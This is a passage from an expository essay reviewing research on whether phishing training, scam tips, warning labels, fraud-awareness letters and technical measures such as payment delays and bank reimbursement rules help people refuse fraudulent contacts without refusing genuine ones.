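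## Whether training and warnings help people refuse the right contacts

A rule such as "never give a card number to someone who rings you" only works if people remember it while a friendly caller is asking for the number. Most evidence on whether people can learn such caution comes from employers who send their staff fake phishing emails and show a lesson to anyone who clicks the link. People have more time to think about an email than they do on a phone call, so training may work less well on the phone than in these trials.

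### Phishing trials at work

In 2023 UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, sent its employees a fake phishing email about once a month for eight months. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed the results for 19,789 people, whom the centre had randomly divided into five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked saw a lesson, which was either a page of text or a series of questions, and either general or about the email that had just fooled them. In the fifth group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

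Training made little difference. Across the trial's ten emails, an average of about 14% of untrained recipients clicked, compared with 12% of trained ones, a gap of 1.7 percentage points. What the email was about mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked in a message about resetting an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked in one about the holiday policy. By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. Employees who had just taken the centre's compulsory annual security course clicked about as often as those who had taken it a year earlier.

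One reason is that few people completed the lesson. They closed the page within ten seconds in more than half of cases and reached the end in only 24%. People who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email than people who saw one but didn't finish it. The finishers may have been more conscientious, but people who finished a lesson that was only reading did no better than those who closed it, so the questions in the interactive lesson may have taught something.

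An earlier trial found that training made employees slightly more likely to click on phishing emails. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) studied 14,733 employees of a large company, which sent each of them eight fake phishing emails over 15 months. A random half of the employees saw a training page, with an optional video and quizzes, whenever they fell for one. This half clicked on 3,593 emails (6.1%), compared with 3,087 (5.2%) in the untrained half. The page may have reassured people. Among survey respondents who remembered it, 43% said it made them feel safe and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails, although only 151 employees completed the survey.

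Three of the same researchers later worked on *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024). According to Ho and colleagues, that study found that training helped slightly, but emails that only warned staff of consequences for failing the next test worked just as well. If so, people mainly need to be reminded that phishing exists.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 campaigns in which a university sent simulated phishing emails to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who hadn't. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these, the researchers estimated that clicking and then seeing a lesson about phishing raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Every click led to a lesson, so the estimate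 can't separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of discovering that clicking did no harm. The increase largely disappeared when the lesson urged people to report phishing or explained the emotions it exploits.

More encouragingly, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that fake emails with immediate feedback cut susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months. The researchers acknowledge they could not fully rule out other causes. A fall over time is also hard to interpret because some emails are easier to spot than others. At San Diego, 17 times as many people fell for some emails as for others, so a switch to easier-to-spot emails could produce a larger fall than training did.

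All these lessons taught staff to recognise a fake. None of the trials tested a simpler rule, such as never giving card numbers to incoming callers, which people can follow without recognising a fake. People might be able to keep to such a rule, since only one of 58 students gave a Social Security number when staged callers in California asked for it.

### Becoming more suspicious or becoming better at telling

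People can avoid more scams by refusing more contacts of every kind, including genuine ones. The trials in San Diego and at the large company counted clicks on simulated phishing emails but not the genuine emails that staff ignored, so they can't show whether staff did this.

Suppose that every message arouses some suspicion, that scams arouse more of it on average, and that the recipient refuses any message above a certain level. Training may lower that level, in which case the recipient refuses more scams and more genuine messages. Or it may widen the gap between the suspicion that scams arouse and the suspicion that genuine messages arouse, so that the recipient can refuse more scams without refusing more genuine messages. Psychologists measure this gap with a number called d′ ("d-prime"):

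d′ = z(share of scams refused) − z(share of genuine messages refused)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who can't tell scams from genuine messages has a d′ of 0, however suspicious they are.

Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023), in *Can you spot a scam?*, measured both kinds of error. They asked 1,000 people in Kenya which of 12 text messages were scams. Eight were real scams that had circulated there, and four were genuine messages from banks and telephone companies. Halfway through, a randomly chosen half of the participants saw the tips such companies usually give, which took about a minute to read. The tips warned about spelling mistakes, unknown senders, shortened links and requests for private information such as PINs.

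Without the tips, people recognised 69% of the scams and 71% of the genuine messages. The tips raised recognition of scams by 8 percentage points and lowered recognition of genuine messages by 9. On these averages, people's ability to tell the two apart (d′) is about 1.05 both with and without the tips, so they became more suspicious but no more discerning. They also became more confident in their answers. Paying people for correct answers made little difference.

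The table applies these rates to 100 contacts, 5 of them fraudulent, and assumes that people refuse whatever they take for a scam.

| Out of 100 contacts | Without tips | With tips | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds refused | 3.45 | 3.85 | +0.40 |
| Frauds accepted | 1.55 | 1.15 | −0.40 |
| Genuine contacts refused | 27.55 | 36.10 | +8.55 |
| Genuine contacts accepted | 67.45 | 58.90 | −8.55 |

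The tips lead people to refuse about 21 more genuine contacts for each extra fraud they refuse. By the cost rule, that is worthwhile only if a fraud costs more than 21 times what a genuine contact is worth. The tips are worthwhile in the delivery call, where they would save $800 in stolen money and lose $171 worth of deliveries. A restaurant that loses $10 on a false booking and earns $10 on a real one would be much worse off following the tips. They do less harm if people check suspicious contacts instead of refusing them. At $2 each, checks on the 8.55 extra genuine contacts would cost about $17.

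People probably make fewer mistakes in practice, because Kubilay and colleagues deliberately chose messages that were hard to classify. Their participants were also only labelling messages. Half earned about 9 US cents for each correct answer and the rest earned nothing extra, so calling a bank's text a scam lost them about 9 cents at most. But the direction of the result is still a problem for any rule that relies on vague caution.

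Senders are partly to blame when people reject genuine messages. Two of the four genuine messages had a feature that the tips warned about, and the tips made people more likely to reject those two but not the others. A bank that never sends links or asks for private details helps its customers tell its messages from fake ones without any training. Only better-educated people and those who used more digital financial services seemed to judge messages better after reading the tips, so this kind of advice may be least useful to the people who need it most.

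In most workplaces, the share of fraud is much smaller than 5%. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month. A filter blocks half of them, but roughly 15,000 malicious ones could still get through, or about one in every 1,000 delivered. If real phishing fools people as often as the fake emails did, training that cuts clicks by 1.7 percentage points would prevent about 255 clicks a month. If the training also led staff to ignore one more genuine email in 1,000, they would miss about 15,000 a month, or 59 for each click prevented. A hospital might accept that, since a single click can let an attacker in, but it should at least count the missed emails.

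### Teaching older adults about scams

Practice seems to teach people more than advice does, at least for a while. In *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided 144 older adults in China into four groups. One group chatted with an AI model that played a scammer, the second tried to talk an AI "victim" out of falling for a scam, the third read a scam conversation, and the fourth read advice. The first two groups became better at spotting signs of fraud than the group that read advice. At a later follow-up, the researchers no longer found a difference between the groups.

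The Center for Retirement Research's *People Can Spot a Scam After Seeing Fakes* describes an experiment that tested people several days after training. Those who had practised on fake emails were better at recognising scams, but those who had read advice, including the US Social Security agency's own leaflets, were not. The researchers did not know whether such practice would work for text messages, and phone calls differ even more from emails.

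A small change in how people read a message does not seem to help. Nolte and colleagues asked half of their participants to focus on the prize letter's exact details and half to think about how they would sum it up for a friend. The two groups were about equally willing to call the number.

The best evidence of a change in real behaviour comes from a trial of warning letters sent to fraud victims. The US Postal Inspection Service, which investigates mail fraud, intercepts some of the letters that victims send to scammers. DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues (2024), in *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization*, randomly assigned older victims identified this way to receive nothing, one letter, or the same letter and five more mailings two weeks apart. The letter told them that they had paid a scammer, warned that others might target them and explained how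 to spot a mail scam. Over four months, one letter reduced repeat victimisation by 8.6% and the full series by 22.4%.

This worked better than most workplace training, perhaps because the letter told people about a mistake they had made and the later mailings kept reminding them. The trial couldn't detect payments that inspectors didn't intercept, and it didn't measure whether people also threw away genuine appeals from charities. Another weakness is that the invented "US Retirement Protection Task Force" sent people in Chicago the same kind of official letter about suspicious activity, so anyone who receives one would be wise to check it independently.

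### Labels on emails and calls

A warning that appears beside a message doesn't require people to remember anything. In the 15-month trial, Lain and colleagues also had the company put a short warning above the fake emails for a third of employees and a detailed one for another third. Employees without warnings clicked 3,964 times, while those with the short warning clicked 1,427 times, 64% fewer. Employees with the detailed warning, which listed reasons for suspicion, clicked 1,289 times, not significantly fewer than those with the short one.

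This effect is far larger than any effect of training, but the company put warnings only on the fake phishing emails. A real filter would also mark some genuine emails, and employees who reacted only to the warning would ignore many of those too.

A familiar name on an incoming call can weaken a spam warning. Munyaka, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *I used to live in Florida*, showed 143 online respondents pictures of incoming calls and asked them to imagine that they knew the people and businesses named. When a call was labeled "Spam", 9% said they would answer if the screen showed no name, and 25% if it showed one. For calls labeled "Potential Spam", the figures were 14% and 21%, a difference that could be due to chance.

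Some respondents who said they would answer may have had good reason, because call labels are often wrong and a friend might really be calling. But 16% still said they would answer if they saw a name, even after the researchers told them that the "Spam" label was always accurate. If a scammer spoofs a friend's number, the recipient's phone will show the friend's name from its contacts.

In a two-week diary study by the same team, 27 people received mock calls through an app. They answered 9% of the calls marked "Spam", 24% of those with no label and 40% of those marked "Verified Caller ID". One participant answered a verified call from an unfamiliar number because it had a Florida area code and he "used to live in Florida". The label showed at most that the number was genuine, and he came up with his own reason to trust the caller. Verified names would help honest couriers get through, but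 they would also make any verification mistake more harmful.

### Protections that work without the recipient

Ho and colleagues conclude that an employer with a limited budget would probably do better to spend it on technical protection than on training. They recommend password managers and hardware keys, though the trial didn't test either. Password managers fill in a password only on the website it belongs to, so the box stays empty on a convincing copy of the login page. Hardware keys are physical devices that people need to log in, so a thief can't get in with a stolen password alone.

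Neither would stop the householder in the delivery call from reading out a card number, because a phone call has no web address for software to check. Once the householder has read out the number, only the bank or card company can stop a theft.

Since October 2024, the UK payments regulator has required banks to reimburse many customers whom scammers trick into sending money, which gives banks a stronger reason to prevent these scams. Frontier Economics evaluated the policy for the regulator, and its *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* reports that losses to such scams through the main instant payment system fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. Ramsey's *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* reports that the number of scams fell by nearly 35,000 a year. The full evaluation, Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026),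 adds that results varied between payment companies and that some fraud may have moved to payments the rules don't cover. Even so, the policy protects people who have never heard of it, and those who are still deceived may get their money back.

A bank can also warn customers just before they pay. In a survey for an anti-fraud company, only a third of British adults said they read such warnings, according to Finextra's *Banks scam warnings failing to stop their customers taking risks*. *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App*, a trial registered by researchers in Ireland, is designed to compare general tips, tips about a specific scam and a visual warning at the moment of payment.

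Enforced delays don't depend on the customer reading anything. Three-quarters of the adults in the same British survey doubted that holding some payments for up to 72 hours would prevent fraud, but their opinion is weak evidence of whether it would. A delay gives a frightened parent time to reach the daughter who is supposedly in jail. It will do less against a scammer who has spent months winning the victim's trust and can wait, and an honest buyer could lose a flat if the deposit arrives late. Delays make the most sense for large payments to new payees, where the possible loss is greatest and few customers would have to wait.

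Some protections let people who are suspicious check with an expert. The company that Lain and colleagues studied gave its staff a button for reporting suspicious emails. Over 15 months they reported 7,191 emails that were not part of the experiment. About half were harmless, but software sorted most of the reports and technicians had to look at only one or two a day. The reports from the last five months pointed to 252 real phishing campaigns. An employee who is unsure can therefore ask and get an answer, and loses almost nothing if the email is genuine. British bank customers can do much the same by ringing 159.

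Software that blocks contacts outright can also miss contacts it should block or block genuine ones, and the recipient may never find out about the genuine ones. If a network silently blocks a clinic's call, the patient doesn't know there is an error to correct. By contrast, a customer whose bank holds a genuine payment will complain, and someone who sees a friend's name beside the word "Spam" can ring the friend back.
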